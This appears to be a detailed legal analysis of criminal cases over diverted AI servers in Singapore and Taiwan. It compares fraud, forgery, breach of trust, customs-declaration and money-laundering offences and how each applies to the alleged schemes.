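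| Accused | What the accused allegedly said | Supplier | Fraud charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Woon and Lim | An Aperia Group company would be the end user | Dell, Super Micro and Asus | Eight each |
| Aperia International | The same, through its officers | One or more of the three | Five |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | The same, through its officers | One or more of the three | Two |
| A-Speed Infotech | The same, through its officers | One of the three | One |
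| Li | Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them out, and he was its employee | Super Micro | Two |
| Luxuriate Your Life | The same, through Li | Super Micro | Two |

The Aperia companies together face eight fraud charges, and each of the three officers also faces eight, so the charges probably concern the same eight sets of statements.

The rule on materiality could make a large difference to the allegation that Li misdescribed his job. Super Micro may not have cared whether he was an employee or the owner, but under section 424B that would not matter if he lied dishonestly or fraudulently.

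Li is also charged with fraudulent trading, which means knowingly taking part in running a company's business for a fraudulent purpose. He faces two further charges, one of helping someone access another company's bank account without authority and one of helping another company's director neglect his duties. Money laundering charges against the Aperia officers and some later buyers depend on the alleged fraud.

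Wei has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer called the charges "misconceived", according to The Edge Singapore. His lawyers told The Straits Times that he and the three companies would contest every charge, citing the "regulatory flux" at the time and the need to comply with the rules of several countries. The American rules changed repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, which could explain why an honest buyer filled in a form wrongly. But those changes are a weak defence against an allegation that Wei knew someone else would get the servers, though they would be a better defence against a charge of breaking an export rule.

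### Suppliers or government agencies as victims

In March 2025 the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, gave a different account of who had been deceived. When a reporter asked what the false representation was and who had received it, he said that declarations to Singapore's own agencies about the servers' final destination, including customs documents, might have been inaccurate. If so, he said in the Ministry of Home Affairs transcript, "our agencies would have been defrauded", and he called that the basis of the investigations.

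The fraud charges name only suppliers as victims. This does not necessarily contradict the minister, who had warned that the information was preliminary and that the charges might change. The police may have started with the customs papers and found better evidence in the emails to Dell and Super Micro. False customs declarations are themselves offences, and Customs was investigating those separately.

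The legal basis may also have mattered. Shanmugam named section 424B, which suits a lie told to a supplier to get a contract. A lie told to a customs officer is less directly connected with a supply contract and would fit section 424A better. He also described fraud as making false statements to get people to do what they otherwise would not. That is close to the old offence of cheating, which requires more than section 424B does.

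### If the supplier was paid in full

A defendant who lied about the end user can still argue that the supplier lost nothing, since it sold its servers at the price it had set, received the money and presumably made a profit. American federal courts have debated this defence for decades, because the wire fraud statute applied in *Pasquantino* covers only schemes to obtain money or property. Two of the cases concerned lies about exports.

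In *United States v. Schwartz* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York upheld fraud convictions of buyers who exported night vision goggles illegally after assuring the manufacturer, Litton, that they would not. The court held that the buyers had deprived Litton of its right to set the terms on which it sold its property, and had damaged its goodwill because Litton was a government contractor whose equipment had gone abroad illegally. The same court had earlier ruled for stationery sellers who lied to get customers to listen to them, because those customers received exactly what they had agreed to buy. In *Schwartz*, the court considered the buyers' assurance an essential part of the bargain.

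The federal appeals court for the western states reached the opposite result a year later, in *United States v. Bruchhausen* (1992). Werner Bruchhausen used companies in California to buy American technology. The companies told the manufacturers that the technology would stay in the United States, but it went to the Soviet bloc. The manufacturers would not have sold it if they had known, but they received the full price. The court held that they had lost only control over where their products went after the sale, and that such control was not property under the wire fraud statute.

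The two cases have almost the same facts as a server case, but they reach opposite conclusions. *Bruchhausen* describes the seller's loss more accurately. Once Dell has sold a server, it has no property interest left in it, and its wish to keep the server out of China looks more like a business or legal concern. *Schwartz* better explains why the lie was serious, since the seller would have kept its goods if the buyer had told the truth.

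The Supreme Court then weakened the reasoning in *Schwartz*. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), a construction company in Buffalo had won a large state-funded development project after its owner, Louis Ciminelli, helped tailor the selection criteria in its favour. Prosecutors argued that the scheme had deprived the body awarding the project of information it needed to decide how to use its assets. The justices unanimously held that a right to such information is not a traditional form of property, so depriving someone of it is not wire fraud.

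After *Ciminelli*, an American prosecutor could not safely argue that a server supplier was defrauded because it lost the chance to make an informed choice of customer. The "right to set the terms of sale" in *Schwartz* is uncomfortably close to the theory the Supreme Court rejected there.

Prosecutors gained a simpler argument from *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). Pennsylvania's transport department hired a painting contractor, Alpha, for work on a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. The contracts required Alpha to obtain some supplies from a disadvantaged business, but the business it named merely passed orders and invoices along. The department was satisfied with the work. The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the fraud convictions of Alpha and its manager, Stamatios Kousisis, holding that using a material lie to obtain money or property is wire fraud even if the defendant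 does not intend to leave the victim poorer.

*Schwartz* and *Bruchhausen* both focused on what the seller lost, whereas *Kousisis* focuses on what the defendant set out to obtain. A chip case easily meets the *Kousisis* test, because servers are property and the buyer lied to get them. The price he paid doesn't change that. *Bruchhausen* is hard to defend under this approach, at least to the extent that it relied on the fact that the manufacturers were paid in full.

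In *Kousisis*, Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but thought that fraud had traditionally required some kind of injury, and he worried about criminalizing lies that hurt nobody. The majority relied on materiality to exclude trivial lies from fraud. Justice Thomas joined the majority, but in a separate opinion he doubted that the rule about disadvantaged businesses had been material to the department.

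A server supplier has a stronger claim to have cared who would use its servers, because American regulators may penalise it for selling to the wrong user. An American defence lawyer would therefore look for evidence that the supplier did not care, such as earlier sales to customers it already suspected.

Most of this debate probably does not arise under Singapore's statute. The statute's definition of "fraudulently" refers to an advantage or a detriment, not to property, and materiality is not required. The defence has a stronger argument if the prosecutor relies on the first meaning of "dishonestly". That meaning requires an intent to cause a gain of property to which the person gaining it is not legally entitled, or a loss of property to which the person losing it is legally entitled. A buyer who has paid for his servers can argue that he was entitled to them. The prosecutor could answer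 that, under the Code, a loss includes parting with what one has, and even the risk of a loss.

The prosecutor doesn't have to win that argument, because the second meaning of "dishonestly" depends only on ordinary standards of honesty. This may matter in Lim's case, because the Singapore Police Force described the alleged representations in her charge as dishonest, whereas its February 2025 statement called those of the first three defendants fraudulent. If a charge relies on dishonesty alone, the court would probably ask whether honest business people sign end-user forms they know to be false.

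Full payment for the servers could still affect the sentence. Judges often measure a fraud by the victim's loss, which may be close to zero here even though the servers were very expensive. A court could use other measures, such as the value of the servers, but these are poor indicators of harm to the supplier.

### What the prosecutor can leave unproved

A conviction under section 424B does not require proof that any chip reached China, so prosecutors could charge the first three men while the servers' final destination was still unknown. If Aperia International told Dell that it would use the servers itself while planning to sell them to someone else, the statement was false even if the servers never left Malaysia. The offence was complete once someone made the statement with the necessary state of mind.

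Fraud on the supplier does not require a breach of American law, so a Singapore court can convict a buyer for lying about the end user even if the true end user could lawfully have bought the same server.

In a fraud case, the prosecutor may not have to prove which chips the servers contained. Singapore's authorities have said only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips, and do not claim that all of them did, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. That uncertainty would defeat a charge of exporting listed goods without a permit. In a fraud trial it mainly affects motive, because a buyer of ordinary servers has less reason to hide who will use them.

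The prosecutor must prove that the statement was false and that the speaker knew it was, or might be. The best evidence would be an agreement with another customer that was already in place when the buyer signed the end-user form. Sales soon after signing would be nearly as good. Prosecutors allege in related charges that Aperia International sold 917 servers to two other companies between May 2024 and February 2025. If they can match those servers to the orders in the fraud charges, it will be hard to argue that Aperia was the servers' end user.

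### A supplier that knew

The fraud charge is harder to sustain if the supplier already knew the truth. In the Super Micro case raised at Taiwan's legislative hearing, American prosecutors charged one of the company's co-founders, a sales manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor in March 2026 with conspiring to divert servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes false documents and dummy servers meant to mislead inspectors. The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 9 October, according to The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Defence lawyers in the Singapore case have an obvious reason to ask whether anyone at Super Micro knew the truth about the orders there, although the American charges do not show that anyone did and the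 company itself is not a defendant.

If a salesman told the buyer what to write on the form, a charge of cheating could fail, because it might be impossible to show that the company was deceived. A charge under section 424B would be less likely to fail. The buyer may have intended to deceive the supplier's compliance staff even though the salesman knew the truth, and even if he did not, he may have been dishonest by ordinary standards. If the whole company knew and wanted the form only for its files, the deception was probably aimed at the US government, and a charge that presents the supplier as the victim would look artificial.

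An innocent supplier can also be an unhelpful witness. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes Super Micro's cooperation with the police in a related investigation as limited. Section 424B helps a little, because the prosecutor does not need the supplier to say that it was deceived. But the prosecutor still needs the supplier's copies of the emails and forms if the buyer has deleted his own.

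The same investigation shows how hard it can be to prove that the person running a company made a false statement on its behalf or knew about it. Huang was Megaspeed's chief executive and one of its controllers, but in February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence of any offence by her relating to the company's possibly inaccurate declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly giving inaccurate information during the investigation, and barred her from returning to Singapore.

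### Vague terms and changed plans

The term "end user" is ambiguous. A cloud company that keeps servers in its own data centre and rents out their computing power to customers in another country could honestly call itself the end user, because it owns and runs the machines. A supplier worried about Chinese customers might have meant the people renting the computing power. Unless the form defines the term, the cloud company's lawyers can say that the company gave a true answer to an unclear question.

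The statute covers misleading representations as well as untrue ones, so a half-truth can be fraud. But the prosecutor must prove that the buyer knew his answer was, or might be, misleading. Suppliers could make this much easier to prove by asking narrower questions, such as which building the servers will be in, who will own them in a year and who will have remote access. A buyer who resells complete servers to another company has far less room to deny knowing this than one who rents them out.

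A buyer may also intend to keep its promise when it makes it, but break it later. A company might buy servers for its own data centre, lose its financing six months later and sell them to a trader. It has broken its promise to the supplier, but it did not lie when it signed the form, and a breach of contract is not a crime under section 424B. The position changes if the company then orders more servers on the same form, because it now knows that its answer may be false.

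Prosecutors might instead argue that the company failed to disclose information it had a legal duty to disclose. Singapore took its offence partly from the United Kingdom's Fraud Act. According to the British government's explanatory notes to that Act, such a duty can arise from the terms of a contract, though a Singapore court would not have to follow the notes. If the supplier's contract required the buyer to report any resale, staying silent might be an offence even if the original promise was honest. Suppliers that want this protection may need to write the duty to report into the contract, because a promise not to resell may not be enough.

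### Lies told outside Singapore

Section 4B of the Penal Code lets Singapore treat certain cross-border offences as committed there if any physical element takes place partly in Singapore. Its schedule covers offences involving fraud, dishonesty or deception. An email from Johor to Dell's Singapore branch, or from Singapore to California, should therefore be enough of a link to Singapore.

The breadth of section 424B leaves fewer ways to link the offence to Singapore. Cheating has several physical elements, including the deception and the delivery of the goods, and any of them can provide the link. The only physical element under section 424B is making the false representation. If the buyer sends the lie from Shenzhen to a supplier in Taiwan and the servers then arrive in Singapore, their delivery does not provide the link.

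Section 4B also covers such cases if the offender intended a gain or loss and it occurred in Singapore. Delivery of the servers to a Singapore warehouse would probably satisfy this condition. If the servers went straight from Taiwan to Malaysia and only the resale profit reached a Singapore bank account, the prosecutor could argue that the profit was the intended gain. The defence would reply that the buyer's gain from the lie was the servers themselves, which he received in Malaysia.

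## Forgery, breach of trust and false customs declarations

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged eight people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The prosecutors say 74 of the servers ended up in China. Taiwan had not made it a crime to export AI servers to China, so they charged forgery and breach of trust, the offence of betraying an employer or someone else whose affairs one manages.

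Lying to customs is another ordinary offence that can apply when chips are diverted. In 2026 Singapore twice charged exporters who allegedly passed off Chinese mattresses as Singaporean to avoid American duties.

### How the servers allegedly left Taiwan

The buyer was Flying Tiger, a Taiwanese company on Nvidia's list of approved customers. UDN's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告* gives the prosecutors' account, which no court has yet tested. In February 2025, Flying Tiger's owner and its general manager, Chen, allegedly planned to resell servers, using a company in Japan as a transit point. By July they knew of someone who wanted to buy the servers.

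They needed help from inside the supply chain. Lin, a senior sales manager at Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary, allegedly told them how the company vetted orders and asked Chang, a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch, for an allocation of servers. Lu, the general manager of a distributor, had his company buy the servers and advance the money, so Super Micro did not examine where Flying Tiger's funds came from. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* identifies the distributor as Albatron.

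On 8 September 2025, Chen signed a statement for Super Micro that named Flying Tiger as the end user and Taiwan as the country of installation. Two days later, Chang and Lin took unsuspecting colleagues to inspect the room that Flying Tiger was supposedly renting from Chief Telecom, a data-centre operator. Flying Tiger passed off a price quotation as its lease. Nobody told the inspectors that the room lacked the power and bandwidth for 130 servers, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026).

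Super Micro delivered two servers and then two batches of 64. The original customer could not pay, so two Chinese customers, A and B, took his place.

| Date | Servers | Route | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2026 | 16 | Direct to China | A |
| 30 January 2026 | 26 | Through Indonesia | B |
| February 2026 | 24 | Through Indonesia | A |
| April 2026 | 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong | B |
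| Stopped by May 2026 | 56 | Declared for Japan, never left Taiwan | A |

Customs officers stopped the last 56 servers by asking for a permit to export strategic high-tech goods. Yu, a trader who handled the exports, allegedly pasted together pages from Super Micro's website and attached them to his permit application. UDN's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴* says these faked papers exposed the case. UDN also reports that Taiwan's coast guard came across the server trade while investigating drug smuggling.

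### Eight defendants or nine

News reports give the number of people charged as either eight or nine. Prosecutors charged eight people with forgery and breach of trust, and a ninth in a related case about money siphoned from a distributor, according to their statement as reported by Taipei Times (2026).

The ninth is a man named Ho. He, Lin and Lu are accused of stripping Albatron of assets, which prosecutors charged as a special form of breach of trust under the Securities and Exchange Act, UDN's *高階AI伺服器輸陸案…檢起訴9人！輝達、美超微台灣分公司都有人成被告* reports. Focus Taiwan puts the sum at NT$39.16 million, on four allegedly false invoices. Lin and Lu are also defendants in the server case, so eight is the right number for the diversion and nine for the whole indictment. (Flying Tiger's owner would be a ninth participant in the diversion, but he is a fugitive and not among the eight.)

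| Defendant | Position | Sentence sought |
|---|---|---|
| Chang | Senior partner manager, Nvidia's Taiwan branch | Five years |
| Lin | Senior sales manager, Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary | Five years |
| Wang | Senior sales manager, Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary | Five years |
| Another Wang | Head of Long Wins, a trading company | Five years |
| Chen | General manager, Flying Tiger | Three years |
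| Tsai | Project manager, Chief Telecom | Three years |
| Yu | Trader who declared the exports | 18 months |
| Lu | General manager, Albatron | A lenient sentence |

Prosecutors asked for leniency for Lu because he confessed and cooperated. They want the maximum sentence for Chang and three others, partly because of their attitude since the offence. They want two more years for Chang than for Chen, although Chen signed the false statement and he and Flying Tiger's owner allegedly made more than NT$600 million. A court may well take a different view of Chang's and Chen's roles in the scheme.

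### False documents

Taiwan's Criminal Code treats a document with a false author differently from one with false contents. Article 210 sets a maximum of five years in prison for anyone who forges or alters a private document and so injures the public or another person, according to the Ministry of Justice's English version. Article 215 sets a maximum of three years for anyone who knowingly makes a false entry in a document they prepare in the course of their occupation. Article 216 sets the same penalty for using either kind of document as for making it.

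Forging a document generally means making it in someone else's name without permission. Yu's alleged attachments fit that description because they were meant to look like Super Micro's own pages. Article 220 extends the law of forgery to electronic records, so the attachments would be covered even if they existed only as computer files.

Chen was the general manager and signed the end-user statement for his own company. Only its contents were allegedly false, so Article 215 is the better fit. Flying Tiger allegedly had another buyer in mind by July, so the claim to be the end user would have been false even if, as the defence could argue, the company found its Chinese customers after Chen had signed. The statement also promised that the servers would not go to parties under US sanctions, but that promise is harder to use against him unless one of the Chinese customers was on a US list.

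The ministry's translation requires that the document "causes injury", but the Chinese text requires only that it could. This matters for Yu because officials had not approved his application and the 56 servers never left. The prosecutor can still argue that fake product information could have misled the officials who decide on permits.

If Yu had exported the 56 servers to Japan without a permit, he would probably have faced no more than an administrative penalty, because Taiwan does not treat Japan as a restricted area. Allegedly faking the papers exposed him to up to five years in prison. It is unclear which entry on the control list the customs officers had in mind, because a B300 server falls below the usual limit for computers. But a forged attachment can be a crime even if the goods needed no permit.

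When investigators detained Yu and two others in May, the suspected offences included using forged official documents, according to 林 (2026), in *輝達晶片高階AI伺服器遭偽報出口中國！ 3業者遭基檢聲押禁見*. Forging an official document carries one to seven years in prison. By August the prosecutors were citing a maximum of five years, so they had probably dropped the allegation about official documents.

The prosecutors charged the eight with both forgery and breach of trust. The table matches each of the main alleged acts to the offence that fits it best.

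| Alleged act | Best fit | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Chen names Flying Tiger as the end user | False entry in a business document | Three years |
| Lin tells the buyer how to pass Super Micro's checks | Breach of trust | Five years |
| Lu has Albatron advance the money, to avoid a check on Flying Tiger's funds | Breach of trust, with Lin | Five years |
| Tsai makes the rented room look genuine | Breach of trust, with Chang and Lin | Five years |
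| Chang and Lin hide the lack of capacity from their colleagues | Breach of trust | Five years |
| Wang of Super Micro learns of the resale and takes a share | Breach of trust | Five years |
| Wang of Long Wins brings in a Chinese customer | Breach of trust, with the Super Micro managers | Five years |
| Yu attaches faked pages to a permit application | Forging and using a private document | Five years |
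| Flying Tiger sends 74 servers abroad | Neither offence by itself | None |

The export of the servers is the main concern in this case, but it is not among the offences in this table. The quotation that Flying Tiger used as a lease is also hard to charge as forgery, because it was apparently genuine. It is more useful as evidence that the people at the site visit were hiding something.

### Betraying an employer

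Someone commits breach of trust under Article 342 of the Criminal Code if, while managing another person's affairs, he acts contrary to his duties and thereby causes a loss to that person's "property or other interest". He must also intend to harm that person or to obtain an illegal benefit for himself or somebody else. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine of NT$500,000, or both.

Chang owed his duties to Nvidia, and Lin and Wang owed theirs to Super Micro. Chen and Yu worked for neither company, but under Article 31 an outsider who takes part in an insider's offence of this kind can also be convicted of it. Breach of trust can therefore cover a whole diversion network, provided at least one member betrayed an employer.

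Taiwan also has an ordinary fraud offence, which carries one to seven years in prison when three or more people commit it together. The prosecutors have not explained why they preferred breach of trust. One likely reason is that fraud under Article 339 requires an intent to take unlawful control of someone's property, and the suppliers were paid for these servers, whereas an insider can breach his duties even if the customer pays in full.

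At a preparatory hearing in October, Chang said that the charges rested on a misunderstanding of his job. He said the process had fixed procedures and many decisions were not his alone. This defence could help him if he only passed papers on, but an employee who hides facts from the colleagues who decide may still breach his duty. According to UDN, prosecutors also allege that he asked Nvidia to speed up the deal before the review was finished.

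Tsai denied the charges at a second hearing in November. He compared Chief Telecom to a landlord and said that customers in the industry often move their servers. A landlord isn't responsible for where a tenant takes his computers, but the comparison doesn't explain why a landlord would help a tenant pretend to have enough space. The Keelung District Court had not yet reached a verdict.

### Nvidia's defence of its employee

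Nvidia disputes the case against Chang. It said its investigation "found no indication that our employee knew of the alleged diversion effort" by people at other companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. It also told Taiwanese officials that he should not be under investigation, and they replied that they were not involved in the legal proceedings.

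The prosecutors answered that Chang was the central figure in releasing the servers. They say he deliberately concealed that Flying Tiger lacked the money for the servers and that a Chinese company paid for them, according to World Journal's *Nvidia員工涉轉賣高階伺服器 基檢：無官員關切*. They had made the same allegations in August and did not publish their evidence.

Nvidia's statement, even if correct, does not fully rebut the charge. Chang could have breached his duty without knowing about the diversion, if he knew that the room was too small and concealed it to get a customer an allocation. But the prosecutor must also prove that he wanted to harm Nvidia or to obtain an illegal benefit for someone. If he believed that Flying Tiger was a real data-centre business that would find more space later, its benefit is much harder to call illegal. The Chinese payment is therefore the most important allegation against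 him. A manager who knew that a Chinese company was paying for servers supposedly staying in Taiwan would almost certainly have realised that they were being diverted.

The published allegations include a clearer motive for Super Micro's two managers, who allegedly earned bonuses worth tens of thousands of US dollars each on the orders. UDN's account mentions no such bonus for Chang, but he could still be guilty, because a benefit to a third person is enough.

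### When the employer profits

The prosecutors allege that the scheme harmed Super Micro and Nvidia, even though Super Micro sold 130 servers and presumably made money on them, and Nvidia sold the chips inside. They say it undermined the companies' sales controls and their knowledge of where their products went, and damaged their reputations and share prices. They also say the companies' exports became subject to compulsory inspection, which delayed deliveries and exposed the companies to penalty payments to other customers.

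The damage to sales controls is the most direct result of the alleged conduct but also the hardest to value. It resembles the loss of information that the US Supreme Court held was not a loss of property in *Ciminelli*. Article 342 of Taiwan's Criminal Code is wider than the American statute because it also covers interests other than property. But Taiwanese courts have generally read these as economic interests, so breaching an internal rule may not be enough without a financial consequence.

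The share price is weak evidence. Investors had other reasons to worry about Super Micro in 2026, including the US charges against one of its co-founders in March. A fall in the share price is also primarily a loss to shareholders.

The penalty payments are the best evidence of harm, because a company can show the contract, the late delivery and the bill. The defence will reply that the authorities caused the delays by ordering inspections. A court could reasonably treat inspections as a foreseeable result of diverting controlled servers, but the prosecutor would need to show that this case, not another, led to them.

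Article 342 also punishes attempts, so the court could convict a manager even if the prosecutor cannot prove a loss. The manager must still have intended to harm his employer or to profit illegally at its expense.

The companies' profit may not cancel the loss. Lin had to ask Chang for an allocation, so Nvidia was rationing these servers and another customer would probably have bought them. If so, selling to Flying Tiger earned the companies little extra, and the penalty payments would leave them worse off.

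Profit matters more as evidence of what the employer wanted, because an employee who does what his superiors want has not betrayed them. Chang's lawyers could point out that Nvidia has publicly defended sales to companies without enough data-centre space, saying that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is no cause for alarm. If Nvidia would have approved the sale knowing the true size of the room, hiding the size may have made no difference. That would not excuse hiding the Chinese payment, unless Nvidia would have accepted that too.

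The prosecutors do not need Nvidia's consent to continue, because Article 343 requires a complaint from the victim of a breach of trust only when the parties are relatives. But a victim that says its employee did nothing wrong is a valuable witness for the defence. Super Micro, by contrast, said that the arrests of its two former employees resulted from its cooperation with the authorities, AP reports. Taiwan has not accused either company of wrongdoing.

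Breach of trust depends heavily on companies' own rules. If a supplier never checked its customers, its salesman would breach no duty by ignoring warning signs. If the directors of a trading company all agreed to divert servers, they would have no employer to betray. A prosecutor would then have to look for a false document instead.

### Lying to customs in Singapore

Customs offences do not depend on any company's rules, because the trader lies to the state. Section 28 of Singapore's *Regulation of Imports and Exports Act 1995* applies to anyone who applies for a permit or must make a declaration under the Act. They commit an offence if they make a statement that is "false in a material particular", or produce a document that is false, altered or not from its supposed author. The maximum penalty is a fine of S$10,000, two years in prison, or both.

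The prosecutor does not have to prove dishonesty. Once he shows that the declaration was false on an important point, the defendant must prove that he took all reasonable steps to make sure it was true. The law also presumes that anyone who signs a declaration knows what it contains. A freight agent who copied a false destination from a client's invoice without checking it properly could be convicted of making a false declaration, though probably not of fraud.

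Singapore's fraud offence carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, which makes it more attractive to prosecutors if they can prove dishonesty. The customs offence is stricter in one respect, in that the false statement must be material. A trader's false job title on a customs form probably would not be material, but a false destination for an AI server almost certainly would be, since customs officers use destinations to decide which shipments need a permit or an inspection.

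### The mattress prosecutions

On 11 June 2026, Singapore charged three companies and three men for allegedly declaring Chinese mattresses worth more than S$23 million as Singaporean when exporting them to the United States between August 2022 and June 2025, according to Singapore Customs' *THREE COMPANIES AND THREE INDIVIDUALS CHARGED OVER ALLEGED SCHEME TO FALSELY DECLARE* (2026). Some of the packaging bore "Made in Singapore" stamps. The United States had imposed anti-dumping duties on Chinese mattresses in 2019 after finding that they were being sold below fair value, according to CNA's *3 charged over alleged scheme to export China-made mattresses as Singapore goods*.

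The US Treasury bore any financial loss, but Singapore's prosecutors charged the men and companies with false declarations and incorrect descriptions under Singapore law. Singapore Customs justified the case by saying that such conduct can damage the country's standing as a trading hub. The home affairs minister had given a similar reason for the server investigation.

A second group faced similar charges on 14 August, over goods worth about S$1.9 million. The day before, the White House had listed Singapore among more than 40 trading partners that exporters might use to evade US tariffs on Chinese goods, according to CNA's *3 charged over alleged scheme to pass off China-made mattresses*. Customs officers had been investigating since February, although the timing of the charges looks suspicious. The company and two of the accused also allegedly evaded about S$111,000 of Singapore's own sales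 tax.

Both mattress cases were still allegations, but this type of prosecution can succeed. ThePrint reports that Singapore sentenced a scrap metal trader who had falsely certified Chinese metal as Singaporean so that it would qualify for lower tariffs abroad.

The mattress cases are an imperfect model for servers because the offence of applying an incorrect trade description, under section 28A, does not cover false destinations. The Act defines a trade description as a statement about where goods were made. The maximum fine under that section is S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater. An exporter who stamps the wrong country of origin on S$23 million worth of mattresses could therefore in theory be fined S$69 million, whereas the maximum fine for declaring a false destination for servers of the same value is S$10,000 per false declaration.

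Origin is also easier to prove than destination. A mattress's place of manufacture is settled before it reaches Singapore, but a server has not yet reached its destination when the exporter fills in the form.

### A true next stop

Suppose a trader in Singapore sends a server by truck to a company in Johor. He declares Malaysia as the destination and gives the company's correct name and address. The server arrives, and a week later the company ships it to Shenzhen. If the form required only the truck's destination and the server's recipient, all his answers were true, even if he had planned the whole journey to Shenzhen.

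If the form instead asked for the final destination, "Malaysia" would be a false answer. The trader would have no reasonable-steps defence if he knew the truth. The Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQ on preventing illegal transshipment and false country-of-origin declarations* (2026) confirms that all declarations must be accurate, including applications for transshipment permits. But an accurate answer to a narrow question can still mislead. Section 28 covers false statements but does not mention misleading ones, whereas Singapore's fraud offence covers both.

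Under the definitions on Singapore Statutes Online, goods that leave Singapore on the same ship or aircraft that brought them, without being unloaded, are neither imported nor exported. A server that stays on board would not normally require an export declaration, so there would usually be no declaration to falsify.

The Keelung servers might have been exported under true customs declarations. Fifty went to Indonesia and eight to Japan, so a customs form naming those countries as the next stop would have been correct. The 16 that went directly to China most obviously broke American rules, but they could have left with even less deception if the exporter described them properly and declared China as the destination.

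Exporters usually have to disclose more on an export permit application than on a customs form. After the first arrests, Taiwan's trade administration reminded exporters of high-tech goods that they must truthfully declare the goods' use and final user, the Central News Agency reported. These extra disclosures are probably why the customs officers' request was so effective. Yu could truthfully say that the 56 servers were going to Japan, but to get a permit he also had to say what they were and who would use them.

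Even with the right question on the form, an exporter can tell prosecutors that he knew only the next buyer. Traders can make this nearly true by putting several companies in the chain and telling each as little as possible. The date of payment may be the best evidence against such a claim. If the exporter declared Japan or Indonesia as the final destination knowing that the final customer in China had already paid, he would find it hard to claim that he believed the servers would stay there.

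## Money laundering, later buyers and company liability

People who never spoke to the supplier can still be charged with money laundering. The fraud is complete once the buyer has lied, but anyone who later takes the servers or the money with good reason to believe they came from a crime commits a separate offence. Singapore's prosecutors have charged three Aperia executives with money laundering involving a house and several bank accounts. They have also charged two companies that bought 917 servers from Aperia International.

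### Which crimes produce criminal proceeds

Singapore's *Corruption, Drug Trafficking and Other Serious Crimes (Confiscation of Benefits) Act 1992* deals with the benefits of "criminal conduct", which mainly means offences listed at the back of the Act. Section 424B, the fraud offence in the server case, has been on the list since the section came into force on 28 July 2023. The list also includes cheating, forgery, fraudulent trading and the unauthorised export of strategic goods, but not the offence of making a false declaration under the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act. A trader who lies to customs about a server's destination therefore creates no criminal proceeds unless the lie also amounts to fraud or another listed offence.

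Foreign crimes count under Singapore's money laundering law if the same conduct in Singapore would have been a listed offence. Lying to a supplier in Texas would qualify, but breaching US re-export rules generally would not unless Singapore controlled the same goods. Parliament has made exceptions for foreign tax evasion and some foreign environmental crimes, such as illegal logging, but not for breaches of foreign export controls. Breaking American rules therefore does not by itself make the profits of a chip sale criminal proceeds in Singapore.

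### Acquiring, converting and knowing

Section 54 of the Act covers anyone who conceals the benefits of crime, converts or transfers them, takes them out of Singapore, or acquires, possesses or uses them. Someone who receives the money in his bank account acquires it, and if he then buys a house with it, he converts it.

The state of mind a prosecutor must prove depends on whether the accused laundered the benefits of their own crime or dealt with the benefits of someone else's. In *Yap Chen Hsiang Osborn v Public Prosecutor* (2019), Singapore's Court of Appeal called the first group primary offenders and the second group secondary offenders.

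| Whose benefits? | State of mind | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| The accused's own | None stated in section 54 | Ten years in prison and a fine of S$500,000 |
| Another person's | Knew, or had reasonable grounds to believe, that they came from crime | Ten years and S$500,000 |
| Another person's | Rash about whether they came from crime | Five years and S$250,000 |
| Another person's | Negligent | Three years and S$150,000 |

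The rules on rashness and negligence took effect in February 2024, three months before the first of the 917-server purchases, so prosecutors could use them if they cannot prove reasonable grounds for belief. Prosecutors also do not have to show that a later buyer knew which crime had produced the goods, only that he had reasonable grounds to believe they came from some offence.

### The house and the bank accounts

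Prosecutors charged Jenny Lim and Aaron Woon with money laundering on 1 July 2026 and Alan Wei on 6 July, according to the Singapore Police Force.

| Accused | Alleged act | Total sum | Part that allegedly came from crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei | Converted money into a house | About S$55 million | About S$38 million |
| Wei | Acquired money in his bank accounts (two charges) | About S$5.8 million | About S$3.2 million |
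| Lim | Acquired money in her bank accounts | About S$1.2 million | About S$1 million |
| Woon | Acquired money in his bank accounts | About S$1.2 million | About S$1 million |

Wei bought the house and received the money in his accounts between July and October 2024, according to CNA's *Tech firm CEO charged with laundering S$38 million in bungalow purchase*. Some of that money may have paid for the house, so adding the sums could count it twice.

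About 69% of the house's price allegedly came from crime. The police have not explained where the other S$17 million came from, but the charge does not require them to, because section 54 applies to property that represents criminal benefits "in whole or in part". Wei denies all the charges. The judge raised his bail from S$800,000 to S$1.25 million.

### Freezing assets before trial

The police have forbidden any sale or transfer of the house and seized about S$1 million in bank accounts. They did not need a conviction for either step.

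One of Singapore's two main ways of freezing assets before trial is section 35 of the Criminal Procedure Code. It lets the police freeze property connected with a specific offence, as Chambers' *Financial Crime 2026* (2026) explains. The order on Wei's house was probably made under section 35, since the police issued it themselves.

A restraint order under the Confiscation of Benefits Act can go further, covering everything the accused owns, including property the order does not describe, and gifts he made in the six years before he was charged. The Public Prosecutor applies to the High Court, without notice to the owner if necessary, and the judge must have reasonable cause to believe that the accused benefited from crime. Prosecutors can obtain an order before bringing charges if they have formally told the suspect that he may be prosecuted, but the court must lift it if no charge follows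 within three months.

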